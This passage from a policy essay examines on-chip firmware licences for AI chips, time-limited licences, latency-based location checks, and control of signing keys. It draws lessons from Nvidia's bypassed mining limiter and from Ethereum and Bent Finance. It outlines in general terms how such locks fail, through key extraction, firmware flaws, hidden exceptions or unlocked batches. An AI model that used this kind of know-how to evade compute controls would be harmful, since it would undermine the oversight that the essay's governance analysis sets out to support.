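AI chips run firmware, built-in software that controls the hardware. Many chips load it only if it has the maker's digital signature, and proposals for chip-level limits build on this check.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes chips that stop working unless they have an unused licence from a regulator. The chip checks the licence itself, so it does not need to be online. It also has to record which licences it has used and block a return to older firmware, or its owner could reuse one licence forever. Petrie thought some existing chips could support this within a year.

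A licence could also limit how long a chip can run. Suppose each licence allowed a chip 1,000 hours of work and a company wanted to train a model for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. Every chip would need three licences, and the regulator could end the training after about six weeks by withholding the second. Renewal could also depend on the chip reporting what it had been doing, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The chip could certify the size of a job while keeping its contents private, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.

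A computer at a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The test fails if someone copies the key out of the chip, and researchers do not know whether current chips could withstand a physical attempt to do that.

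All these checks bind the owner of a data centre but not whoever holds the signing key, who can issue unlimited licences or approve firmware that omits the limit. Today the chip's maker usually holds the key, and its government might be able to give it orders. If the US government required licences for American chips, it could restrain foreign buyers and American companies while licensing its own chips freely. The arrangement Aarne and Petrie considered, in which several states must sign each change, is meant to prevent this.

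In February 2021 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold a graphics card designed to run at about half speed when used to mine ether, so that more cards would go to gamers. The next month Nvidia released a test version of its software that accidentally removed the limit. In 2022 a company that served miners found a way to remove it completely. Nvidia's limit was meant to steer sales, and a lock that protected national security would presumably be much stronger, but any lock of this type could fail in the same two ways.

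The companies that design and make the chips could also get around a limit. A designer could leave a hidden exception in the lock, or a factory could produce a batch without it. A government that controlled TSMC's factories could ask for unlocked chips.

An owner who has the chips in his own building can examine and alter them in private. Petrie concedes that his design is open to physical attack, but thinks the equipment might be expensive and the attack hard to repeat on thousands of chips. If it took a technician two days to unlock each chip, 200 technicians would need about four working years to unlock 100,000. But a flaw in the firmware might let someone unlock all of them in an afternoon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", but says that security cameras and other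 measures that reveal tampering may help. Baker and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that on-chip checks face "severe, unsolved" security problems, and that correcting a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

### When code holds its controllers

Code is most likely to bind the people who control it if they need the cooperation of many independent people to change it. Ethereum's hard fork needed thousands of miners, while the thief at Bent Finance needed only one key.

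For code to bind controllers, they must also lose something valuable if they abandon the restricted system for another. The miners who founded Ethereum Classic could copy the whole ledger for free, but most users and businesses stayed with the new version of Ethereum, and Ethereum Classic's currency sold for a fraction of the price. A ruler who copied a restricted AI model would lose much less if he had unlocked chips to run it on. Locks on hardware make leaving harder, at least until he has stockpiled unlocked chips or built his own chip factory.

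Tampering also has to be visible to people who can respond in time. After the theft at Bent Finance, the thief reinstalled a clean version of the code to hide it, but the public ledger had recorded both changes. Changes to a chip in a military data centre leave no public record, so outsiders would need inspectors, cameras or licences that expire. The DAO's investors got their money back largely because the attacker had to wait about a month to spend it. A ruler who secretly changed the instructions of his police machines might need only one night, so a delay before new instructions took effect would matter as much as the record of them, and someone other than the ruler would have to control it.
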